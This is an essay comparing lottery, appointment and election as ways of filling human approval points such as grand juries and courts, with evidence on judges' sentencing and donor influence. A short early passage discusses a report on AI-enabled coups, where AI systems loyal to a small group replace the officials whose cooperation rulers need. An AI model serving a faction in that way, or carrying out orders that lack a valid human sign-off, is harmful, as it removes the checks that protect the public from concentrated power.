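# Lottery, appointment or election: which way of choosing human checkpoints best resists capture

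## What a human checkpoint is and how its members are chosen

A human checkpoint is a point at which an action cannot lawfully go ahead until a particular person or panel approves it. Criminal justice has many of them. Police generally need a judge's signature before they search a house, and in a jury trial the court cannot punish the defendant unless the jury votes to convict. Whoever gives or refuses the approval holds sign-off power. Societies fill these positions mainly by appointment, election or lottery (which political theorists call sortition), and the choice affects how easily an organised group can gain control of the approval.

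The federal grand jury in the United States is an everyday example of a human checkpoint. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the federal government can't try anyone for a felony, roughly a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unless a grand jury first approves the charge or the accused waives that right. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), a grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must agree to indict (approve the charge). They decide only whether there is probable cause to think that the person committed the crime, a far lower bar than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict at trial. If fewer than 12 agree, the result is a "no bill", and the felony case stops there unless prosecutors succeed with another grand jury. Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a running record of recent refusals by courts and grand juries, describes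 that as unusual. Even if the grand jury approves the charge, the United States Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, must also sign the indictment, according to the U.S. Courts' *Handbook for Federal Grand Jurors*.

In this report, a faction is any organised group, in or out of government, that wants a checkpoint to serve its own ends. Examples include a crime family with a member under investigation and a prosecutor's office ordered to charge a president's critic. Capture occurs when a faction gains reliable influence over how sign-off power is used. The influence must be reliable, so a group that happens to like one decision hasn't captured the checkpoint.

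A checkpoint's decision rule (the number of votes a panel needs in order to approve) can make it much easier to capture for one purpose than for the opposite one. The crime family and the prosecutor's office want opposite things from the same grand jurors. An indictment needs 12 votes however many jurors are present, so the prosecutor always needs 12 jurors. The family needs 12 jurors to withhold their votes when all 23 are present, but only five when 16 are present, the minimum for doing business.

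### Why mandatory approvals matter more than they did

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. The people who carry the rifles, process the arrests and keep the electricity on can all refuse, stall or leak. Most of this checking isn't written into any constitution. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that advanced AI could remove it. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has had to win over many soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do those people's work, one person or a small group could manage without them, particularly if the systems are loyal to that group or the group alone has access to the most capable ones.

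The argument matters for checkpoints because a mandatory approval doesn't depend on anybody's labour being needed. A government that no longer needs clerks to prepare ten thousand prosecutions still needs grand juries to approve them, for as long as the law requires it. As informal refusals disappear, formal ones matter more, and a faction gains more by capturing the checkpoints. But a legal requirement only works if someone or something further down the line stops when the approval is missing. If machines carry out the order and nobody has built them to check for a valid sign-off, the grand jury's refusal won't stop them. A capture-proof panel therefore seems to be worth little by itself, but machines that do check give no protection if the faction already controls the people who sign.

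### Appointment

Under appointment, someone already in office picks the decider. How the decider can lose the post matters at least as much as who picked them. At one extreme, tenure is secure, as with federal judges. The president selects them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. The framers hoped this would separate judges from politics, according to the Texas Politics Project's *Judicial Selection Methods for Courts of Last Resort Across the States*. A few states have similar arrangements. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Judicial Selection* (2015) listed Rhode Island, where judges serve for life with no age limit, and Massachusetts and New Hampshire, where they serve a single term until they turn 70.

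At the other extreme, the appointer can dismiss the decider at any time and for any reason. Many American regulators recently moved much closer to that extreme. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional. Presidents can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, however, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The trade commission ruling didn't change how presidents choose commissioners, but it changed the commissioners' job by removing their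 protection from dismissal.

Renewable terms lie between the extremes. In several states the governor decides whether a sitting high-court judge gets another term, while in Hawaii the commission that vets candidates decides. The Brennan Center counted 36 states that used a nominating commission to help fill high-court vacancies. In 29 of them, the governor or other appointing authority had to choose from the commission's list. The governor usually appoints some of the commission's members, so governors partly shape the list that limits their choice.

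### Election

American states elect judges in three ways. In a partisan election, candidates run under party labels, usually after a primary. In a nonpartisan election, candidates also compete, but parties don't choose the nominees, and some states forbid candidates to declare a party. (Michigan combines a nonpartisan general election with party nominations.) In a retention election, the sitting judge has no opponent, and voters say yes or no to another term. Nebraska's ballot reads "Shall Judge ___ be retained in office?" According to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Voters' Guide to Nebraska's Judicial Retention Elections*, a new judge faces a retention vote at the first general election more than three years after appointment, and every six years after that. Ballotpedia's *State supreme court elections, 2026* listed 63 of 344 state supreme court seats as up for election that year: 15 in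 partisan elections, 24 in nonpartisan elections and 24 in retention elections.

These categories overlap. A retention election usually follows an appointment, so voters can remove a judge they never chose. Illinois and Pennsylvania instead hold a contested partisan election first and retention votes afterwards. Of the 21 states that the Brennan Center found electing high-court judges in contested races, none filled mid-term vacancies by election; in 19 of them the governor named a replacement who served until a later vote. Many "elected" judges therefore first reach the bench by appointment. The hybrids also explain some of the disagreement among published counts. The Brennan Center counted seven states with partisan elections for their highest courts, while IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, counted nine.

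People fight over these selection rules because they expect them to affect rulings. In August 2026 Kansans voted on whether to start electing their supreme court justices, who are now appointed and then face retention votes. Republicans who wanted more conservative decisions on abortion and school funding had long sought the change. About 62% of voters opposed it in the late count on election night, according to Kansas Reflector's *Kansas voters reject constitutional amendment on judicial selection by wide margin* (2026).

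### Lottery

A lottery has three parts that are easy to confuse. The pool is the list of people officials draw from, the draw is the random selection, and the panel is the group that ends up deciding. Lotteries differ mostly in what happens before and after the draw.

Federal grand jurors are chosen by something close to a lottery of the whole population. Courts draw names at random from voter lists, supplemented by other sources where necessary, and federal law requires a "fair cross section of the community". The eligibility rules still exclude many people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Juries* (2015), a juror must be an adult citizen who has lived in the district for a year, speaks, reads and writes English, is fit to serve, and has no felony conviction or pending felony charge. A judge then considers requests to be excused.

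California uses a lottery to choose part of the commission that sets its electoral districts, but it draws from a vetted list. Volunteers apply with essays and letters of recommendation. A review panel in the state auditor's office cuts the pool to 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 others. Each of four legislative leaders may then strike up to two names from each group, which can reduce the pool from 60 to 36. Next, the auditor draws lots for eight seats, and those eight members choose the other six. According to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission, a map needs nine of the 14 votes, with at least three from each of the three groups. The commission has real sign-off power because its vote settles the maps for a decade, but chance fills just over half its seats.

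Citizens' assemblies, panels of residents who study a public question and make recommendations, usually combine chance with quotas. In DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from an organisation that promotes them, organisers first invite between 10,000 and 30,000 people picked at random. They then hold a second draw among those who reply, so that the panel matches the population. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who reviewed such panels for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found this two-stage method in 59% of cases. The quotas nearly always covered gender, age, geography and some measure of income or education. Nearly everyone has the same chance of being invited, but only people who reply can be chosen for the panel.

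### Which panels can bind anyone

A trial jury hears the prosecution's evidence and any from the defence, then returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty. It has the strongest sign-off power of any lottery panel in ordinary use, because the same government cannot try a person again for the same offence after an acquittal. A grand jury's refusal is less binding because the prosecutor may be able to seek an indictment again, and its approval only starts a case.

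Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that the vast majority of citizens' assemblies were advisory, with the authority expected to respond and give reasons. Still, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55 cases for which the OECD had data, though authorities that had done so may also have been readier to supply the data. A stronger version exists in the German-speaking region of Belgium, whose parliament voted in 2019 to create a permanent Citizens' Council. According to Carnegie UK (2026), the council sets the agenda for temporary panels, which send recommendations to parliament. Parliament must debate each recommendation and give an opinion on it, but *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective* (Clarenne) points out that the panels have no power to decide. Such an assembly is therefore not strictly a checkpoint, since nothing has to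 wait for its approval. Advocates of lottocracy, government by lawmakers chosen by lottery instead of election, would give such panels far more power.

Japan's Committees for Inquest of Prosecution show how much it can matter whether a panel's decisions are binding. Each committee has 11 members, drawn by lot from the electoral register for six months, who review prosecutors' decisions not to charge someone. For sixty years the committees could only advise. According to *Involvement of Victims in Criminal Proceedings*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, they questioned the prosecutors' decision for 17,603 people between 1949 and 2010, and prosecutors then charged 1,472 of them, about one in twelve. Since May 2009, a committee can force a case to court by deciding a second time that the person should be charged, and a lawyer named by the court then prosecutes it. Committees forced six people's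 cases to court this way in 2010.

### Five routes of capture

A faction needs only one working route to capture a checkpoint, and each way of choosing the checkpoint's members leaves different routes open.

The most direct way for a faction to capture a checkpoint is to install the person who decides. If a governor appoints that person, the faction has to win over the governor or the commission that writes the governor's list. If voters elect them, it needs a candidate and the means to win. In a lottery, there is nobody to lobby for a particular name, so the faction has to influence the pool, the draw, or the excuses and strikes that remove people after the draw and before the panel is seated.

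If someone the faction doesn't want already holds the seat, the faction can put pressure on that person through their career. This works on anyone who wants another term or a promotion, and on anyone whose appointer can dismiss them. A grand juror has no next term to protect. Service normally ends within 18 months, and a court can usually extend it by no more than six months. Employers and neighbours could still put pressure on jurors, though.

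Bribes and threats can influence a decider who has no career at stake. A briber has to know whom to pay and would like to check that the vote was delivered. The grand jury rules make both difficult. Jurors must keep the proceedings secret, and without a court order the record of how many voted for an indictment stays closed and nobody may ask how a juror voted. A judge's name, by contrast, is normally on the ruling.

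An honest decider can also be captured by someone who controls what the decider hears. Grand juries are exposed to this because a government attorney presents the evidence and the jurors usually hear nothing from the defence, although the attorney must leave the room while they deliberate and vote. In a citizens' assembly, the organisers choose the experts and the reading material. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that members had a right to request information or invite speakers in 35% of cases.

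Finally, a faction can remove the decider or override the decision. A president can dismiss a commissioner who serves at the president's pleasure. A court can excuse a grand juror for good cause or discharge the whole panel, and a prosecutor who has lost before one grand jury can look for another. Legislators can try to rewrite the method of selection. A faction inside the government needs none of these methods against an advisory panel, because the authority can reject the panel's recommendation and publish its reasons.

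## The case for choosing by lot, and its critics

Someone who picks a panel deliberately can look for people who are honest, careful and familiar with the subject, while a random draw ignores those qualities. Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, built a defence of lotteries on this apparent defect in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). He argued that a lottery keeps every reason out of a choice, so it can't favour the most careful candidate or the governor's business partner. A lottery is therefore worth using when keeping out bad reasons matters more than losing good ones.

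A lottery keeps reasons out of only the selection of panel members. Once chosen, the members can still decide a case for any reason, including prejudice or a bribe.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers appointed by an honest governor get 80% of cases right, those appointed by a captured governor get 20% right, and a random panel gets 60% right. The random panel does better on average if the chance that the governor is captured is above one in three. If training raised the panel's accuracy to 70%, that threshold would fall to one in six. The real numbers are hard to find and will differ between checkpoints.

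In a review of Stone's book, Adrian Vermeule (2012) pointed out that lotteries can also help when people can't agree which reasons are bad, a use Stone hadn't clearly identified. One voter may think a judge's views on abortion are the best reason to choose her, while another may think the choice should ignore them. Both might accept a lottery as their second choice.

Oliver Dowlen, who wrote a history of political lotteries, calls the draw a "blind break" because nobody's wishes can affect it. People can still act with intent before the draw, when they write the eligibility rules and compile the pool, and after it, when they lobby or train whoever was chosen. For Dowlen, the main reason to choose officers by lot is to limit anyone's power over who gets the job. *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (Equality by Lot, 2013), a post on a blog about lotteries in politics, criticizes this as an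 "exceedingly narrow function". It is narrow, but valuable because it blocks the most direct route of capture. How valuable it is depends on what happens before and after the draw. In California, for instance, politicians can strike names before the draw for the redistricting commission.

Stone and Dowlen later worked with the political scientist Gil Delannoi on *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* (Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone 2013), which lists eight supposed benefits of lotteries, including a panel that resembles the population and less conflict within the elite. They thought the case was strongest for preventing corruption and domination. They would therefore have randomly chosen citizens guard the political process, for example by writing and enforcing ethics rules for legislators, and leave policy to others. They also knew of no society that had filled a powerful one-person office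 by lottery alone. Athens drew a new president of its council every day, but the job was largely ceremonial. Caution about one-person offices makes sense, because a crank who holds one has no colleagues to outvote him.

### Guerrero's case against elections

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, argues for replacing elected legislatures with citizens drawn by lot, which would give them far more than a guardian's role. He made the case in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and at length in the book *Lottocracy* (2024). In a shorter essay, *The lottocracy* (2014), he argued that modern policy is too complex for voters to hold officials to account, and that capturing elected officials is too easy and too valuable for powerful interests to pass up.

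A single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study what their representative does. They also get one vote to judge several years of decisions on dozens of subjects. If a legislator slips a tax break into a long bill, the company that benefits will notice, but most voters won't. The company can then reward the legislator with campaign money or a later job. Elections also filter who reaches office, because candidates need publicity, which costs money. Guerrero's 2014 article reported that nearly half the members of Congress were worth more than a million dollars, and that more than half were lawyers or bankers. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, reject Guerrero's conclusion but accept most of this diagnosis.

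*Constituency Juries* (2025), an article on using lotteries to check politicians, cites American research which found that most citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy, especially when they conflicted with those of the wealthiest. Studies of several European democracies reached similar conclusions. But these studies compare policy with public opinion only under elected governments, so they can't show how much of the gap between the two comes from elections, or whether a legislature drawn by lot would close it.

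Guerrero's remedy is legislatures whose members are chosen by lot, each responsible for one subject such as health care or trade. Amanda Greene (2026), in a review of *Lottocracy*, describes 20 of them with 450 members each. Other assemblies would carry out the policies and coordinate the work. Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature* describes an earlier version with 30 legislatures of 300 people serving three-year terms. Both designs have 9,000 legislators in total. None of them would need donors or a party's nomination, and each would have years to learn a single subject.

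Guerrero also expects propaganda to work less well under a lottery. Advertisers can make voters like a candidate, but they can't tell a future legislator how to vote on the details of a bill that doesn't exist yet. Landa and Pevnick think he underestimates the advertisers. Energy companies, for example, could spend money on changing the whole population's beliefs about climate change, since anyone might end up in the energy legislature. Well-funded groups could also build broad ideologies, recruit people to them, and reward lottery winners who championed them. This seems right to me as a prediction about motives, but nobody has evidence of how well such campaigns would work.

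### Why lawmaking lets influence back in

Samuel Bagg, a political scientist at the University of South Carolina, agrees that lotteries resist capture but would use them for a different purpose. Bagg (2022) points out in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that nobody can lobby for a particular name in an honest lottery. Cheating is possible, but he thinks the simplicity and openness of a draw make it unusually difficult.

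Random selection also removes most career incentives. A regulator may go easy on an industry because it might later hire her, or follow the party line because she wants a promotion. A bus driver who is chosen by lot and returns to her job next week has much less to gain from either. Bribes and threats remain, but Bagg expects the authorities to police those more easily than a vague hope of future employment. Researchers can measure whether career incentives change decisions, and American judges make a good test because they keep their posts under several different rules.

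Finally, Bagg argues that career officials share an outlook. Even when they come from varied backgrounds, they tend to defer to experts, hold consistent ideologies and notice the partisan stakes of a decision. Bagg grants that these habits often help, but argues that they also create shared blind spots, which wealthy interests can encourage. Avoiding these blind spots is the least certain of the advantages of choosing by lot, because ordinary people have blind spots too, and knowing whose are worse requires evidence about the particular kind of decision.

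Guerrero's legislators would have all these advantages on their first day, but they would also have a lot to learn. A health law affects the budget, and the budget affects schools and roads, so Bagg thinks that even gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. Legislators who serve for years would make contacts, join factions and begin political careers, while those who serve briefly would depend on whoever briefs them. Landa and Pevnick similarly argue that long terms help special interests, which have time to cultivate the members, and that short terms help the bureaucracy, which can also stall until the next group arrives.

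Limiting each legislature to one subject only partly helps. Somebody still has to divide money between hospitals and railways. Guerrero gives coordination to separate assemblies, but their members would need briefing too, on a wider range of subjects. In the invented example above, training raised a random panel from 60% to 70%. Training run by a faction could just as easily lower the figure.

Other proposals keep the elected legislature and add a randomly selected chamber that can only accept or reject its bills, as the political theorist Alex Zakaras has suggested. That chamber would be a true checkpoint, but Landa and Pevnick point out that the people who write the bills would keep most of the power. Suppose the government currently spends nothing on a programme, and a typical member of the chamber would like to spend $10 billion and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending.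 That member will accept anything below $20 billion, because it is closer to $10 billion than zero is. A legislature that wants to spend $19 billion can therefore get its bill approved.

John McCormick, another political theorist, would let a panel chosen by lot veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during its year in office. Landa and Pevnick answer that the legislature could split a large law into many small ones, of which the panel could veto only one. Limiting a panel's power gives factions less reason to capture it but also makes it less able to stop them.

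### The citizen oversight jury

Bagg would instead give random panels a much narrower question. A citizen oversight jury would work like a trial jury for government decisions. Its members would serve for a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory so that the panel didn't fill with enthusiasts. Opposing advocates would argue over whether officials had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. The jurors would answer yes or no, using a standard of proof that lawmakers had fixed beforehand.

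In an oversight jury, the opposing advocates matter as much as the lottery. The organisers who brief a citizens' assembly can look neutral even if they are biased, whereas the advocates before a jury have obvious interests and can challenge each other's claims. The jurors also don't set their own agenda, since each case begins with a specific decision or accusation. Cases could reach a jury automatically, for example whenever a merger or contract exceeded a certain value, or only when an outside group with the right to appeal brought them.

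Suppose a country creates such a jury for every defence contract above $500 million. (The figures and voting rule are invented.) The defence ministry wants to pay one company $900 million to service its transport planes, although a rival bid $700 million for the same work. The ministry can't sign until a jury has ruled, so officials draw twelve adults from the whole population. The rival's lawyers argue that the winning company manipulated the officials who scored the bids, and the ministry's lawyers reply that the rival has a poor safety record.

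The jurors have to decide whether the challengers have proved beyond reasonable doubt that the company manipulated the officials, when the public's interest was to get the service cheaply. They don't have to decide whether the country needs the planes. If nine of the twelve say yes, the jury can cancel the award or send it to a judge for further review, depending on the powers lawmakers have given it. The company couldn't have cultivated the jurors in advance, because nobody knew who they would be. After the draw, it would need to win over four of them to save its contract.

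The ministry could get around this by splitting the work into two contracts of $450 million, which would avoid the jury. A high standard of proof would also let through the kind of influence that worries Bagg most. If an official favoured the company because she hoped for a job there, there may be no email or payment to show the jury. Bagg allows for lower standards in other cases. Challengers to a merger, for example, might only have to show harm to the public interest. But that is a broad question, and the broader the question, the more jurors need the kind of training that Bagg wanted to avoid.

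If outsiders can trigger the review, the groups best able to pay for appeals may be the ones that the jury should restrain. Bagg makes a similar complaint, in a summary of the article for the *American Journal of Political Science*, about existing public comment procedures for regulations, which industry has largely taken over. Bagg worries most that another body with a veto could obstruct useful reforms. An automatic trigger reduces the advantage of groups that can pay for appeals, but it does little to prevent this obstruction.

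### Accountability and the offer of a job

Elections let voters replace a bad official, and the fear of losing gives officials a reason to behave. Landa and Pevnick argue that lottery winners would have power without either restraint. If a trade group became known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs, an elected member would have to weigh the reward against the risk of angering voters, but a member drawn by lot would not, because they are leaving office anyway. The philosopher Cristina Lafont made the same objection to Bagg in a panel discussion, transcribed in Hennig, Lafont and colleagues' *Debating Sortition* (2023). She expects a good job offer to tempt a random citizen more than a politician, because the citizen has power only once in a lifetime and could use it to change their life.

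Bagg replied that the state could forbid jurors to work in the industry concerned. Such a ban would be unfair to a regulator who had trained for that industry her whole life, but it would hardly burden someone who had studied it for a week. This is a good answer for short juries, but a weaker one for Guerrero's legislators, who would spend years becoming specialists. A company could also get around the ban by hiring the juror's brother. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* also asks why Guerrero's safeguards against such rewards couldn't work for elected politicians.

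Landa and Pevnick consider other safeguards and find problems with each. Relying on civic duty means expecting people to give up large rewards voluntarily. Punishing bad decisions would frighten many people away, so those who agreed to serve would no longer resemble the population. Forcing people to serve under threat of punishment would solve that, but they think it would restrict freedom too much. They may well be right about a legislator's term, but a compulsory week on an oversight jury is much closer to ordinary jury duty.

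Brett Hennig, who co-founded the Sortition Foundation to promote citizens' assemblies, disputes that accountability depends on elections. An American president in a second term can't run again but still faces courts and a free press, and assembly members have to defend their reports in public. For checkpoints, however, the secret votes that hinder bribery also make it harder for the public to criticise a juror. A panel can publish its reasons without saying who voted for them, but this gives up some protection against bribery and some public scrutiny.

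Lafont's deeper objection is that lottocracy would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few strangers. She adds that good policy often needs public cooperation, so persuading an assembly to accept vaccines or climate measures doesn't help much if the rest of the country isn't convinced. Bagg's juries would require less deference, because elected politicians would still make the laws. Lafont said she agreed with 80 or 90% of his article, and she favours random panels for questions such as electoral districts, which politicians would otherwise decide despite having a stake in the outcome.

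Landa and Pevnick would mostly limit random panels to informing voters and politicians, without sign-off power. Their argument is about public policy, and if it applied to every binding decision, it would also count against trial juries. Bagg's proposal depends on whether judging capture is more like judging a crime or making policy. A bribery accusation over one contract looks like judging a crime, while a dispute over whether a merger concentrates too much power looks more like making policy.

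Evidence from citizens' assemblies can't settle whether choosing by lot resists capture. Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, doubts that lottocracy would deliver the better government its supporters promise. According to Equality by Lot's *Umbers: Against Lottocracy* (2019), one of his reasons is that we can learn little about a legislature from good deliberation in a citizens' jury, because outsiders have far more reason to influence a legislature. Landa and Pevnick make a similar point about British Columbia's citizens' assembly, which considered a new voting system, a subject without obvious winners and losers in advance. They also acknowledge that evidence can't yet decide their own comparison, since there are no lottocracies to study. An oversight jury with real power over valuable contracts would be a better test than another advisory assembly.

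Umbers also argues that stricter campaign finance rules could reduce the influence of the rich without abolishing elections, and that any government has to take account of their economic power. The blog's reply was that neither point rules out a lottery doing better. That is fair about economic power, because a company can threaten to close a factory whether the government is elected or chosen by lot. It is less convincing about campaign finance, because the case for replacing elections gets weaker if less drastic reforms would fix much of the problem.

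### Organised opposition and constituency juries

A legislature drawn by lot has no opposition party waiting to take over. Greene thinks this is a serious loss, because lottocracy leaves mass movements with no obvious way to turn their anger into a change of government. She draws on John Stuart Mill, who wanted parliament to give opponents of the prevailing view a place to stand. Guerrero answers that a single-issue legislature would give reasonable disagreements a better hearing than an election does, and that losers could accept a fair lottery as readily as a fair vote. Where groups simply oppose each other, he sees little hope under any system. Greene objects that real conflicts rarely fit only one of these categories, since a strike can be both a reasonable disagreement and a fight between two groups.

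Political parties also help resist capture. *Constituency Juries* argues that party researchers give politicians an alternative to lobbyists and civil servants, and that mass parties supplied the organised strength behind reforms such as the welfare state. Oversight juries would leave parties in place, which is fortunate because jurors go home after the verdict. If a government ignores their decision or abolishes the juries, a party or some other lasting organisation will have to fight back.

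The article's own proposal uses a lottery to make elected politicians more accountable. Each constituency would have a jury of about 50 randomly chosen residents, serving compulsory, overlapping three-month terms. After a week of discussion, the jurors would question their representative every month. They could censure the representative or trigger a recall election, in which all the constituency's voters would decide whether to remove the representative. The French politician Ségolène Royal suggested something similar in 2006, apparently by accident, when she merged two separate parts of her programme. Polling found 59% of the public in favour and 34% against, but politicians from several parties attacked the idea and she withdrew it within a week.

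A representative can vote without asking a constituency jury first, so the jury isn't a checkpoint, but it could make representatives harder to capture by giving a group of voters the time and a reason to watch them. Jurors could also start a recall, which now often takes an expensive campaign that a wealthy group can sponsor. If each of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives had 50 jurors at a time, the country would need about 87,000 a year. A faction that wanted to protect or remove one representative could still concentrate on a single jury, but it would have to win over new jurors every few months.

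## Elected and appointed judges: how keeping the job shapes decisions

Bagg's claim that career incentives sway officials is easiest to test on judges, because courts record their decisions. Most of the research comes from American states, where the rules for keeping the job vary.

Someone can capture a court by installing a sympathetic judge (selection) or by making a sitting judge worry about losing the job (pressure). *The Role of Judicial Political Affiliation in Criminal Sentencing Outcomes* (2020) reports that elected Republican judges in Ohio imposed longer prison terms than elected Democratic ones. Many of them would probably do so even if voters could never remove them. A plain comparison of elected and appointed judges mixes the two effects, so the most useful studies follow the same judges as the pressure on them changes. Separating the effects matters because a single long term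 might relieve the pressure but would not change who gets the job.

### Sentencing before an election

After winning a partisan election, Pennsylvania's trial judges face a retention vote every ten years. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences that these judges imposed for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. They compared sentences from different points in the term, controlling for the recommended sentence, the defendant's background and whether the defendant pleaded guilty, and in one version also for fixed differences between judges. Although the terms are long and the judges have no opponent on the ballot, they gave longer sentences just before a vote than just after one, by 24 to 37% of the median sentence of about a year. Across all the cases, the extra time totaled between 1,818 and 2,705 years in prison.

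Huber and Gordon explain this pattern by how little voters know about trial judges. If a released prisoner commits another crime, police unions and victims' families have good reason to publicise the short sentence. Almost every convict complains that the sentence was too long, so those complaints get little attention. A judge who wants to keep the job is therefore safer being harsh, even in a liberal district. The data fit this fairly well. Even the judges whose backgrounds predicted the harshest sentencing became harsher as the vote approached, and the increase was largest in the most liberal districts. Elections for prosecutors don't explain the pattern, because judges in the same district face election in different years. The increase also appeared in Philadelphia, where the court assigned most of these cases to judges at random.

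Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, found evidence in Pennsylvania's sentencing data that judges with a harsh record became more lenient before an election while judges with a lenient record became harsher, as if to correct their reputations. Elections would then pull judges towards the middle, which is much less useful to a faction than the pattern Huber and Gordon describe, in which a tough-on-crime group gains from every approaching election. In both accounts, a defendant's sentence depends partly on how soon the judge faces an election.

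Washington State's trial judges face nonpartisan elections every four years. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning, a difference of about 10% of the average sentence. Judges also went above the recommended range about 50% more often. The increase ended once a judge no longer risked losing the election, which for most judges was when the deadline for challengers to enter the race passed.

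Judges in their last term before retirement showed no such cycle. They had reached the bench in the same way as their colleagues but had no election ahead of them, so this is good evidence of pressure rather than selection. Sentences for less serious crimes didn't follow the cycle, and neither did sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule. The possibility of an opponent is apparently enough to create the pressure, because few judges actually faced one. In 456 attempts at re-election, only 39 judges had an opponent in the primary and four in the general election.

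These findings don't show whether judges sentence too harshly before elections or too leniently after them. Many people think elected judges should respond to voters, so doing so isn't in itself capture. But an organised group can use that responsiveness to capture judges if it can decide which cases voters hear about.

The effect is also less common than the early studies suggested. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, ran the same test on serious crimes in ten states. They found cycles in Washington, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, where earlier researchers had also found them, but in none of the other six states with judicial elections. Georgia's and Minnesota's figures were precise enough to rule out a cycle as large as Pennsylvania's, but Alabama's, Colorado's and Tennessee's were too noisy to settle the matter. Even the positive results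 are a bit fragile. Only North Carolina's was statistically significant under both ways of calculating the margin of error, while Washington's was significant under one and Pennsylvania's under the other.

Dippel and Poyker think competition explains the differences better than the formal rules do. The average judicial race attracted 34 donors in North Carolina and 30 in Washington, but only six in Kentucky. Ten states are too few to establish the cause, but a judge who has never seen a colleague face a serious opponent has less to fear from an election.

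### Death sentences and public opinion

Appeals against death sentences offer the simplest comparison of elected and appointed judges. Reuters reviewed 2,102 such rulings by state supreme courts over 15 years, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* (2014). Courts reversed 11% of the sentences in the 15 states that elect their justices and 26% in the seven that appoint them. The gap is large, but the states differ in other ways, including how readily their juries impose death in weak cases. *Judicial Politics, Death Penalty Appeals, and Case Selection* (Blume and Eisenberg, 1998) found no correlation between selection method and reversals in earlier data.

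Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014), in *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, could test this better because some states changed their rules while the same justices stayed on the bench. They collected 12,777 votes in 2,078 cases between 1980 and 2006. They found the strongest pressure to uphold death sentences in nonpartisan elections, although lawyers' organisations had long regarded partisan elections as the worst system. Their explanation is that a Democratic voter who sees an advertisement attacking a Democratic judge may still vote for the party. If the ballot shows no parties, the advertisement may be the only thing the voter knows about the judge.

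Where 60% of the public supported the death penalty, justices facing nonpartisan elections upheld death sentences nearly 80% of the time, while those facing partisan elections upheld them only slightly more than half the time. The gap closed as public support rose, because justices facing partisan elections upheld more sentences and the others already upheld most of them. When a state switched from partisan to nonpartisan elections, an individual justice became an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence.

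The direction of that last result is more reliable than its size. The estimate is for a state where the public is almost evenly divided, but support for the death penalty never fell below 60% in the partisan-election states used to calculate it. Only Arkansas and North Carolina made the switch during the study's main period, and their justices cast fewer than 350 of the votes afterwards. The death penalty also had majority support wherever these cases arose, so the study can't show whether justices would respond as readily to a public that opposed it.

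Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone worried about capture is that the pattern was absent before 1987, although states had been electing judges for generations. In 1986 Californians removed three supreme court justices, including Chief Justice Rose Bird, after an interest group had attacked their votes in death penalty cases. Similar campaigns followed in other states, and the differences between systems appeared in those years. Elections seem to have put much more pressure on judges once organised groups learned to use them.

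### Campaign donors

Voters have their own opinions about crime, but most have none about an insurance company's appeal, so the pressure in such cases comes from campaign donors. Kang and Shepherd (2011), in *The Partisan Price of Justice*, examined every state supreme court case over four years and found that elected judges favoured business more often as business gave them more money. Shepherd's later study, *Justice at Risk* (2016), analysed 2,345 business-related opinions from 2010 to 2012. Justices facing partisan elections voted for the business side 59.4% of the time, well above the rates under nonpartisan elections (48.8%) and appointment (46.3%).

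Those figures don't show whether judges change their votes to please donors or donors choose candidates who already agree with them. An oil company would rather fund a sympathetic candidate than try to change an unsympathetic one. Kang and Shepherd (2026), in *Free to Judge Revisited*, tried to separate the two effects by following 31 elected justices in eight states who reached the compulsory retirement age between 2000 and 2023. They compared each justice's votes in business cases in the last term with those in the term before, when re-election was still possible. The sample included almost 6,900 decisions.

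A rise from about 31% to 41% in the share of a justice's campaign money that came from business was associated with a 5.4-point increase in the chance of a vote for the business side in the earlier term, and a 4.6-point increase in the final term, when the justice could not run again. The difference is statistically significant, and Kang and Shepherd describe it as roughly a 15% weaker influence. Their earlier book, which compared retiring justices with other justices, estimated a drop of half to two-thirds.

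The new result confirms, as Kang and Shepherd say, that re-election biases judges, but about 85% of the link between money and votes remained in justices' final terms. Much of that is probably selection, with donors backing justices who already agree with them. Some may be gratitude, since a justice in a final term still knows who paid for the last campaign, but we can't distinguish the two with this design. These figures suggest that a rule against second terms would remove only a small part of what donors get for their money. The book's larger estimate would make the rule much more attractive, but it comes from comparing different justices, while the new study covers only 31.

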